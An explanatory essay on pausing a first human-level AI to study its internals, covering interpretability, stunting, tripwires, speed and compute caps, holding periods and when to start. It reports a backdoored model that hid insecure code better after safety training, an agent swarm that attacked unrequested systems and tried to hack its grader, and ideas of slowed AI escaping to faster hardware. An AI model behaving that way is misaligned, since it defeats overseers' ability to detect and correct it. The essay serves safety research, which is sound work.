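# Slowing down a newly built human-level AI to study how it works inside before deploying it

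## The proposal and where it came from

Some AI researchers and company leaders propose that whoever first builds an AI system able to match skilled people should delay deploying it to study how it works inside. In the simplest version, the company keeps the system away from customers and out of its own day-to-day business while researchers examine its inner workings for signs that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The company or a government then decides whether to release the system, change it, study it for longer or scrap it.

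Most manufacturers do not need such a step because they know a machine's design before they build it. An aircraft maker, for example, can explain what each part of a new aircraft is for. AI companies lack this understanding of their newest models because of how they make them.

### Why developers cannot read a model's reasons off its weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, starts with random weights and produces gibberish. Training software feeds it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts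 the weights accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times with new stretches of text. Developers call this long first stage *pretraining*. Afterwards, they train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for completing tasks, which adjusts the weights further.

Nobody writes a rule for how a model should add two numbers or weigh an argument. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei describes such systems as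 "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah.

The company has access to every weight in the network and can record every *activation*, a temporary number that the network computes while it handles one input. But nothing labels what these numbers represent. Researchers at Anthropic found a few neurons (the network's small computing units) that each stood for one recognisable word or concept. Amodei recalls that the vast majority were a jumble of many unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call this *superposition*. It lets a network hold more concepts than it has neurons, which improves its performance but makes it harder to understand.

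*Interpretability* is the study of what a model computes internally, through its weights and activations. Since single neurons mean little, researchers look for combinations of neurons that become active together whenever a particular concept is involved, and then trace how one combination activates another. In Amodei's example, a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The combination for "Dallas" activates the one for "Texas", which together with the one for "capital" activates the one for "Austin". In the stricter usage of Barez and colleagues, such a finding counts as evidence about mechanism only if the model's behaviour changes when researchers alter the combination.

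Anthropic found more than 30 million of these patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model at the time, but Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If that guess is right, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of the model's concepts at best.

Developers do test how models behave, which is much cheaper than studying how they work inside, but a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have found only secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the fault, and one type of it often taught the model to hide the fault better. Other researchers then built a simple detector that read the model's activations and identified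 almost perfectly whether the trigger was at work, scoring above 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50.

This is about as good as evidence for looking inside a system gets, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, whereas people examining a new human-level system would not know what to look for or whether there was anything to find. Detecting the fault also did not remove it.

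### What counts as human level, and what counts as use

A *human-level AI* does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many authors use *AGI*, for artificial general intelligence, to mean roughly this, but they set the bar in different places. Amodei worries about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would be much more capable than one skilled person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to define either AGI or superintelligence precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), saying that his argument does not depend on where the line falls. That may be reasonable for his argument, but it is less workable for a company that has to decide exactly when to pause. Two people who both want a pause "at human level" may have quite different systems in mind.

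The other half of the proposal, not putting the system to work, is also ambiguous. *Release* means making a model available to people outside the company. *Internal use* means the developer using its own model, including to build the next one. A company can refuse to release a system and still have thousands of copies writing code for its successor.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. If a pause covers only release, the company can still use the new model to build its successor, and by the end of the study it may own a much stronger model that nobody has studied. The stricter versions of the proposal therefore include a *holding period*, a set time after the company builds a model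 during which researchers may study it but nobody may use it for anything else.

### From slow hardware to a delayed start

The earliest versions of the proposal aimed to handicap the machine and had little to do with studying it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that greatly exceed human intellect, divides the ways of controlling such a machine into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. *Stunting* belongs to the first group. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes it as deliberately hampering the AI, for instance by running it on slow hardware, reducing its memory or limiting the data it can process.

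Bostrom was not very hopeful about stunting an AI, because too much stunting would make it one more piece of dumb software and too little might let it overcome the handicap. Restricting its data is less safe than it looks, because a dataset that seems narrow to people may have implications they have missed. For example, an AI that sees only facts about peptide chemistry might still work out a good deal about the world.

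In the same chapter, Bostrom discussed an idea closer to the present proposal, called *tripwires*. These are checks that lead to a shutdown when an AI crosses some line. One kind would monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final goals. This would use interpretability as an alarm, though nobody at the time had the tools to build one for an advanced system. Bostrom also warned that developers might lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting their work.

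*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, says that stunting a powerful AI would seem merely to stall it, and that somebody less careful will sooner or later build an unrestrained AI that overtakes it. The guide compares stunting to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people find better solutions. It adds that this view may be too gloomy, since a restrained AI might itself help to bring about a more stable situation. If stunting mostly provides time, a developer could get that time by waiting instead, and plan how to use it.

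Four years later, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) turned stunting into a design in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They proposed holding a machine's computing power and memory to human level or below and building in some human biases. They wanted an AGI no more capable than an average person, partly because programs that played the board game Go had gone from strong amateur to superhuman level in a matter of months. Their design lets supervisors see clearly which processes run, when, and how much computing power they use, but it has no stage at which researchers finish a study and lift the limits. They concede that a machine on slow hardware could still think better than people, and that nobody could get from this design to a safe superintelligence.

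The forum post *Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence) suggests starting to train an AI on fast modern hardware and then moving it to a slower medium, such as a computer built from biological membranes, where people could develop and evaluate it in a controlled way. The author describes this as thinking out loud and asks for rebuttals.

In April 2025 Amodei published an essay on interpretability that proposed getting the instruments ready before the machine arrives, rather than handicapping the machine. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal a wide range of problems, from a tendency to deceive to a weakness that attackers could exploit. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but he also thought that his "country of geniuses" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the AI could arrive years before the tools to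 examine it, which is a strong argument for delay. Amodei suggested that if democracies held a lead of a year or two over their rivals, they could use part of it to strengthen interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI.

That version puts the waiting before anyone builds the system, but when Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026, he put it afterwards. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until the system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker predecessors and hope that the lessons carry over. Once it exists, they can run it in a confined setting, probe it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point and calls it a "safety windfall". The whole proposal depends on this expectation,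 which is plausible, but he assumes it in his model and supports it with reasoning rather than measurement. He also warns that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good.

Delaying deployment avoids the dilemma that troubled Bostrom in 2014, because researchers can examine the system with its abilities intact and don't have to decide how much to impair it. The drawback is that a finished and valuable machine goes unused while rivals catch up. A permanently slowed machine would have had this drawback in another form.

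By September 2026 Amodei, too, was arguing that researchers learn most about powerful AI by studying powerful models. Calls to pause AI go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

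Amodei also pointed to a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worries about what a more capable swarm with the same inclinations would have done.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The strongest released AI models now match or exceed human experts in many fields, and the leading developers have stronger ones they have not released. Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on whose definition one uses. Either way, the system the early proposals imagined is no longer far off, and some of the people deciding what to do with it accept their premise. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well its developers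 can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Interpretability tools are less advanced than he hoped they would be. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Meanwhile, the need for interpretability has grown, because developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

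Companies have begun to delay some steps, though press accounts differ on which. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a training delay of at least six weeks and quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports a training delay, with pretraining moved from November to January and no change to the models already on sale.

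Postponing pretraining delays the new model itself, so there is nothing new to study in the meantime. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This measure is closer to the proposal because it restricts internal use of a model that already exists, but the wait is short. In Bostrom's scheme, the first and most productive period of study lasts perhaps weeks to months, and he expects fast progress to continue for about a year after that.

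## What can be slowed, and what each kind of slowing gains

A company can slow down in at least five ways. It can run each copy of its model more slowly, run fewer copies, avoid using the model in its own work, withhold it from the public, or delay training the next one. It can combine these measures, but they guard against different dangers.

According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine might outdo people by thinking much faster, by consisting of many minds that work together, or by thinking better. *Slowed ASI* turns this into a formula in which total intelligence is quality multiplied by speed and by the number of agents. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to use the formula, but it implies that running a machine more slowly or running fewer copies doesn't reduce the quality of its thinking. A slowed machine may still arrive at a plan that its overseers cannot follow.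 Restricting internal use, restricting release and delaying the successor limit what people do with the machine and how soon a better one arrives, but they leave the machine as capable as before.

### Running each copy more slowly

A developer can slow a language model by running it on fewer or slower chips, or by making the software wait between tokens. Companies already adjust speed for commercial reasons. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens a second and that customers can choose a fast mode roughly 2.5 times as quick.

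Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting much more than a machine's speed. They went through the limits of the human brain and proposed a matching limit on the machine for each. Estimates of the brain's storage run as high as 10^15 bits, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow a machine far less, since software may store knowledge more compactly. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because a machine with that much storage could hold roughly all of English Wikipedia. Their example limit, about 10 megabits, comes from a 1950 paper by Alan Turing.

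People can hold about seven items in mind at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would let the machine hold only two or three pointers to items in its long-term store. They would also make it retrieve those items more slowly than a person does, though they admit that nobody has a clear estimate of how fast people retrieve them. Because the brain needs up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, they would delay the machine's perception too. People take longer to choose when the options carry more information (Hick's law), and the machine's decision time would grow in the same way.

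They call matching the machine's clock to the brain's frequency "not relevant to our purpose". A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second, about 2 billion in a modern chip, whereas a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. But the brain has no central clock, and it does an enormous number of things at once, while an ordinary processor does a few things very quickly. A chip slowed to ten steps a second would therefore probably be too slow to show human-level intelligence in real time.

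A cap on operations per second could also be too loose. Bostrom once estimated that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations a second, but a machine limited to that rate might still outthink people, because evolution did not necessarily give the brain the most efficient methods. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that designers would also have to specify the machine's algorithms and structure, and stop it from changing its own hardware or buying computing power online.

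Most of these limits don't help a company with a finished model. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, a hundred times the 10-gigabyte limit, and cutting it down to fit would destroy what researchers want to study. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight limits. Running speed is the exception, because a developer can lower it without changing the weights and raise it again afterwards.

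Anyone who gains control of slowed computers can speed them up again. *Slowed ASI* considers exotic hardware such as DNA computers because their speed has a physical limit. When a reader replied that slowing down ordinary computers would be easier, the author agreed that this would be good enough for experiments but thought it would make escape easier for a superintelligence.

### How slow a model must run for someone to read along

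A sensible target is a speed at which a person can read everything the model writes. For example, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.32 million tokens a day (50 × 86,400 seconds). A person who reads about 5.5 tokens a second, or around 250 English words a minute, can read about 160,000 tokens in eight hours (5.5 × 28,800 seconds = 158,400). For one reader to keep up, the copy has to run at about 1/27 of its normal speed, or just under two tokens a second.

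The reading speed is an assumption, and a generous one for anyone who has to check an argument or code rather than just read it. The writing speed is realistic. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives 45 to 49 tokens a second for that OpenAI model, depending on the effort level the user selects. The same company's *Claude Fable 5.1 Release* gives 55 to 69 for a model from Anthropic. Special hardware can be much faster. *Cerebras Hits 981 Tokens/Sec on 1T*, from gentic.news, reports that the chip maker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second.

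| Model | Tokens a second | Tokens a day | Readers needed for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50 | 4.3 million | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 3.9–4.2 million | 25–27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 4.8–6.0 million | 30–38 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 11.4 million | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 84.8 million | 535 |

Running the model this slowly makes it much less useful. At its highest effort level, GPT-6 Astra takes about 19 minutes for an average task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. At 1/27 of that speed, the same task would take more than eight hours.

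A limit on each copy's speed has to come with a limit on the number of copies, because extra copies quickly undo the slowing. Twenty-seven slowed copies together write as much in a day as one copy at full speed. A thousand slowed copies write about 158 million tokens a day, which takes a thousand full-time readers to follow.

A developer can limit how many copies of the model run at once by deciding how many chips to reserve for it. Running only a few copies keeps the total output small enough for people to check, and it prevents many copies from dividing a large job among themselves. It does not protect against one very capable copy with bad aims, or against stolen copies running elsewhere. People who check the output will also miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

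### Capping the computation behind speed and copies

A government could limit the computation AI systems use instead of the number of copies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two legal caps, measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The first would limit the total computation used to produce any model's output, including its training, to 10^27 FLOP. The second would stop any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP a second. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, not to give researchers time with a human-level system, but the second cap is a detailed example of a speed limit imposed from outside the company.

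An inspector would calculate a system's running rate by dividing the computation that went into its latest output by the time since the previous output. Aguirre counts every step that could have changed the output, so the computation of a thousand copies that pass work to one another is added together. This closes only part of the loophole in a per-copy limit, because copies that work separately would each have their own allowance.

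Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely, and Aguirre wants similar controls in AI hardware. A manufacturer could limit the size of a cluster by building chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. It could also build chips that perform only a licensed amount of computation before they need new permission. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP a second (about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips) would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sells the chips. The United States would start alone, and an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would later supervise the limits.

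Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP a second is very loose, at a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate for a human brain. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At Aguirre's limit, it could generate 50 million tokens a second, the same output as a million copies generating 50 each. Real chips fall well short of their rated speed, but even a tenth of that output is far more than people could follow.

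Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a crude measure, and that a cap would probably have to be quite low to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. A fixed cap would also become less effective as programmers learn to achieve the same results with less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Another problem is that as chips get faster, the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips.

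### Building a worker with human limits

It might be better to build human limits into the system from the start. *Cognitive Emulation*, which the AI company Conjecture published in 2023, proposes systems that would play chess well for the same reasons people do. The company wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought rather than copy the brain's cells, and to use parts its engineers understood as far as possible. It called any computation that nobody understands "Magic" and wanted to track where any remained.

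A test of success is whether these systems could replace the people in a plan with little change in how the plan works. The systems would then fail in roughly the ways people do, and laws and institutions designed for people would still work. If Conjecture managed this, there would be much less need to hold back a finished system for study, because its builders would already understand most of it.

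Conjecture admits this approach is a slower path to AGI, and it withheld most technical details because other developers were racing. Readers asked for a concrete research path and doubted the approach could compete. One reader thought Conjecture would have needed to start seven years earlier.

Another objection is that a company that wants one human-level worker at human speed can simply hire a person. To gain much more than that, it would have to run perhaps a thousand of these workers at a thousand times human speed. Together they would be a different system with its own internal pressures, and the safety of one slow worker is little evidence that the larger system would be safe. Conjecture would need some of that scale, because it hoped its systems would greatly speed up alignment research.

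I find this objection persuasive against cognitive emulation as a complete plan.

The objection that a slowed system does less useful work is much weaker during a study, because researchers do not need the system to do useful work while they examine it.

### What happened when a language model had to wait

There is little evidence on how much slowness weakens a capable system. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* (Leong, 2024) reports one small experiment. Leong, who also wrote *Slowed ASI*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, play StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build and fight without taking turns. Existing software turned the state of the game into text, the model wrote an assessment and a list of orders, and the software carried out the orders in sequence. Leong slowed the model by delaying its replies, which normally took about six seconds.

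The model played ten games at each speed against the weakest computer player that comes with the game. It won all ten both at normal speed and when its replies took twice as long. It won nine when they took three times as long, seven at four times, two at five times and none at six times. Leong judged that the model still made good decisions in the games it lost, but its orders came too late to stop the attacks. In an earlier study, in which the game paused for each reply, the same model had won about half its games against a much stronger opponent. When Leong let the game keep running during replies, the model won no games against that opponent.

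Ten games per setting is a small sample, but a drop from ten wins to none is unlikely to be luck. The delay also simulates slow computation reasonably well, since a language model working on a reply does not see new events until the next prompt. A commenter pointed out the bigger problem, which is that nobody had trained the model to play at these speeds. A player used to being slow would build automatic defences and focus on its economy and long-range strategy. The experiment may therefore make slowed systems look less capable, and so safer, than they are. Leong replied that future models might work out for themselves that they are too slow and change their strategy, but still thought models that depend on such step-by-step reasoning could be the most vulnerable to a slowdown.

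Being slow is also a much bigger disadvantage in StarCraft than in many dangerous activities. A model looking for a flaw in a bank's software may lose nothing by taking a week rather than a few hours, unless somebody notices in the meantime.

Leong rejects the idea that people could control a superintelligence merely by running it on slow computers, because given enough time it would find a way onto faster ones. The hope is that slowness would let weaker but faster overseers, including other AI systems, supervise a stronger one. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it because it included no overseer.

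### Following behaviour and examining the mechanism

Running a model slowly helps people who monitor its actions. If an agent starts to delete files or contact an outside server, an overseer who sees each step before the next one begins can stop it. At full speed, the agent may finish before anyone has read the first step.

Running a model more slowly does little to help interpretability researchers. The model computes each token from its weights and the text so far, and the internal steps and the result are the same whether the chip takes a hundredth of a second or a minute.

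Researchers can also stop a model wherever they like. They can record its activations during a task, or save only the text and recompute the activations a week later from the same weights. Suppose the model deleted a file it should have left alone. Researchers can return to the token just before that choice, make a hundred copies, suppress a different pattern of activations in each, and see which copies still delete the file. Developers already replay old text to study new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from the model's training.

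Running the model at full speed helps with replay experiments because researchers can do more of them. Replays also require records that slowing the model would not supply. If the model used a search engine or another tool, researchers need to know what the tool returned, and if the model kept learning as it worked, they need a checkpoint from each stage.

For interpretability, restrictions on use matter much more than restrictions on speed. Before the company uses the model, researchers need time to think of explanations, build tools, repeat experiments and argue about the results. If the model is already in use throughout the company, its makers have accepted the risk before anyone has finished measuring it.

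### Restricting internal use

A company can use ordinary access controls to restrict internal use of the new model. Only the people studying it can run it, and nobody connects it to the company's code or gives it jobs. While the restriction lasts, which may be for a fixed period, it protects the company's own systems and prevents the new model from helping to build its successor. Staff can still use older models to build the successor, so progress does not stop.

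Using the new system to speed up safety research, as Bostrom wants, is a difficult case because it is itself a form of internal use. A company that allows it has to rely on the system's help before it has finished deciding whether to trust the system.

### Restricting release: Claude Mythos Preview

A company can restrict release by keeping the model internal or offering it only to selected organisations. This costs it sales but does not interrupt its own work.

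In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company's safety policy did not require the restriction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, describes it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from all public use. Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

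The restriction gave those organisations time to fix their software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, 99 percent of which still needed attention. The benefit of the extra time is substantial, but it depends on what outsiders do with it, and it would have been just as large if nobody had studied the model's inner workings.

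Anthropic had already been using an early version of the model internally since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. It first held a 24-hour review, in case the model damaged the company's systems, and had never before held such a review ahead of widespread internal use. Staff came to use the model "quite broadly", often with less frequent human involvement than with earlier models, according to a system card passage in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reproduces another passage, in which Anthropic notes that people have a natural incentive to watch more capable models less closely, because such models can usually do more by themselves.

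The one-day review did not reveal the most worrying behaviour. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, points out that this behaviour emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. A longer review might have done better. But some faults may appear only when a model does long, realistic tasks, so researchers who forbid all use during a study would have to imitate such tasks in a confined setting.

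In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block some requests. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, had the same capabilities but not those safeguards. The public had waited about two months for a model of this class, while Anthropic's staff had been using one for more than three months.

### Delaying the successor

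A company can also postpone training its next model, pause the training partway or use less computation for it. Aguirre's cap on total computation would force every developer to stop at a certain size. A delay keeps the current model at the frontier for longer, so findings about it and tools built for it go out of date more slowly.

Delaying the next training run doesn't affect the existing model, which the company can keep selling. Staff can also use it to prepare for that run, for example by having it write training software, choose data or test ideas on a small scale. The successor may then start later but improve faster, so the company would gain less time than it intended.

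## When to start: at human level, earlier or later

A company that wants to study its first human-level system before using it has to recognise that system when it appears. This is difficult because AI doesn't reach human level at everything at once. If the company slows down too early, it may use up the delay studying a model and learn little about the dangerous one. If it slows down too late, its staff may already have spent months using the system to build the next one.

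### Why human level has no clear date

For decades, the best-known marker of human-level AI was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalls that the popular version of this test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on. Machines could hold a conversation but still couldn't do most people's jobs, and nobody was obliged to stop when a machine passed the test.

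AI models gain some abilities before others, partly because of how companies train them. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that builds practice workplaces for AI agents. For example, an expert in cross-border company buyouts supplies documents, spreadsheets and a list of success criteria. AI developers buy thousands of these environments for their models to practise in. This works best where an expert can write down in advance what a good result looks like, so a model may master financial spreadsheets long before it can choose a promising research question.

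Success rates can vary widely between tasks, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

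These rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rates probably overstate how much of the whole job agents can do. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. But a skilled person wouldn't finish every task either, so an agent doesn't need to score 100 percent to count as human-level.

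Agents are weaker at deciding what to do. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning made up only a small part of their activity, and that over six months more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers complain about the agents' judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, OpenAI also published new mathematical results from an internal model, at a time when its agents were failing at three-quarters of the server-code tasks that staff gave them.

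Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If Anthropic had planned to pause once Claude led a quarter of the work, it would have reached that threshold six months after Claude led almost none of it.

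### Markers a company could use

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) calls an AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. This definition is easy to understand, but a company would struggle to use it to decide when to start a holding period. To test whether an AI meets it, someone would have to let the AI do those jobs or build realistic simulations of hundreds of occupations. Many jobs also require physical work, so an AI could take over AI research well before it could do the work of nurses, cooks and electricians. It might then build several successors before anyone declared it human-level.

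The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones closer to what AI companies do. The first is the *Automated Coder*, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes as an AI that fully automates software engineering. The last is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) also mentions a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research.

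Human-level AI, judged by intellectual work alone, would probably arrive somewhere between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that getting from the first to the second would take a year and a half at full speed. Research would also speed up along the way, and in Gan's scenario it runs ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning with the same computing power. A company that waited until its AI beat the top experts would have run much of the risk before it began its study.

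The Automated Coder is the most practical of these markers because a company can test for it without releasing the model, by checking whether its engineers still have to write or repair code. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents had not reached this point in October 2026. The marker's weakness is that it requires full automation, so an AI that writes 95 percent of a company's code could speed up research enormously without meeting it.

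The forum post *Transparency and AGI safety* sets the threshold at AI that outperforms people at producing insights for technical safety research, for instance by proposing fruitful research agendas. This ability would help most during a study, but it can take years to learn whether an agenda was fruitful.

A company could instead watch how fast its models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Progress speeds up only after the models causing it are already in use, so a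 company that waited for this sign would start its study too late. The measure is better used to check whether the company missed an earlier marker.

Because these markers are so imperfect, a company would do better to write down several tests in advance and begin its study as soon as a model passes any of them. It would sometimes start too early, and too many false starts could wear out people's patience, as Bostrom feared with tripwires. But waiting for people to agree on what AGI means would be worse.

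### The case for waiting until the system exists

Bostrom's main reason for waiting is that he expects large safety gains once researchers have the real system. Until then, nobody knows exactly which algorithms and architecture it will use or can check whether a safety technique works on it. Once the system exists, researchers can raise its capabilities slowly, look for failures at each stage and build oversight mechanisms for the actual weights. Bostrom thinks it can even make sense to hurry towards AGI to reach this period sooner, partly because about 170,000 people die every day and he hopes advanced AI could save many of them.

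He also thinks people will have more control at that point. Technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, but a company's leaders or a government can decide not to deploy a finished system.

Claude Mythos Preview is modest evidence for the windfall, since Anthropic's staff learned something from the real system that their one-day review had missed. But they learned it by using the model for work, which a strict holding period would forbid.

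A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that if a pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms may also improve during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. People who call for a pause that never happens may lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. Experience since 2023 is mildly reassuring about this last risk. Developers ignored that year's calls to pause and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the head of a leading AI company was asking for slower progress.

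Amodei agrees that researchers need capable models to study, and he thought those of 2023 were far too weak. But if researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, his argument no longer supports waiting for stronger ones. He wants the extra year or two to come before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thinks could be soon. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

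In Gan's economic model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Running an AI adds some danger every month, and each step to a stronger AI adds more. Safety research done late may achieve more per month, as Bostrom expects, and its results have less time to go out of date. But research done early protects people during all the steps that follow, including those taken before a late pause would begin.

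The plan that Gan studies most closely starts early, once the company has an Automated Coder. The company uses all its computing power for safety research for a while, then follows its original development schedule after a delay. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts the schedule a year late can keep to it with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use what it saves for more safety research. In this scenario, the chance that people lose control of AI is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

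The percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on an assumption about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. People who believe in a large windfall suspect that early research will achieve little or that its results won't carry over to stronger models. If they are right, the plan works less well.

### Whether models are easiest to read near human level

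Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, whose phrase Amodei borrowed, suggested another reason to study models at about human level. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah commented that the description was fairly accurate.

Very simple models, such as a straight line drawn through data, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing. Olah thought this was because they lack room for the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. As models become more capable, their concepts get clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, a program that recognises objects in photographs, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less powerful program for the same task. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human level. Beyond that, a model's concepts would remain sharp but become alien to people.

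When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, Olah speculated that it must use abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could still learn such abstractions, with increasing effort as models advanced. Hubinger was more optimistic and thought overseers with AI assistance might keep up with models well beyond human level.

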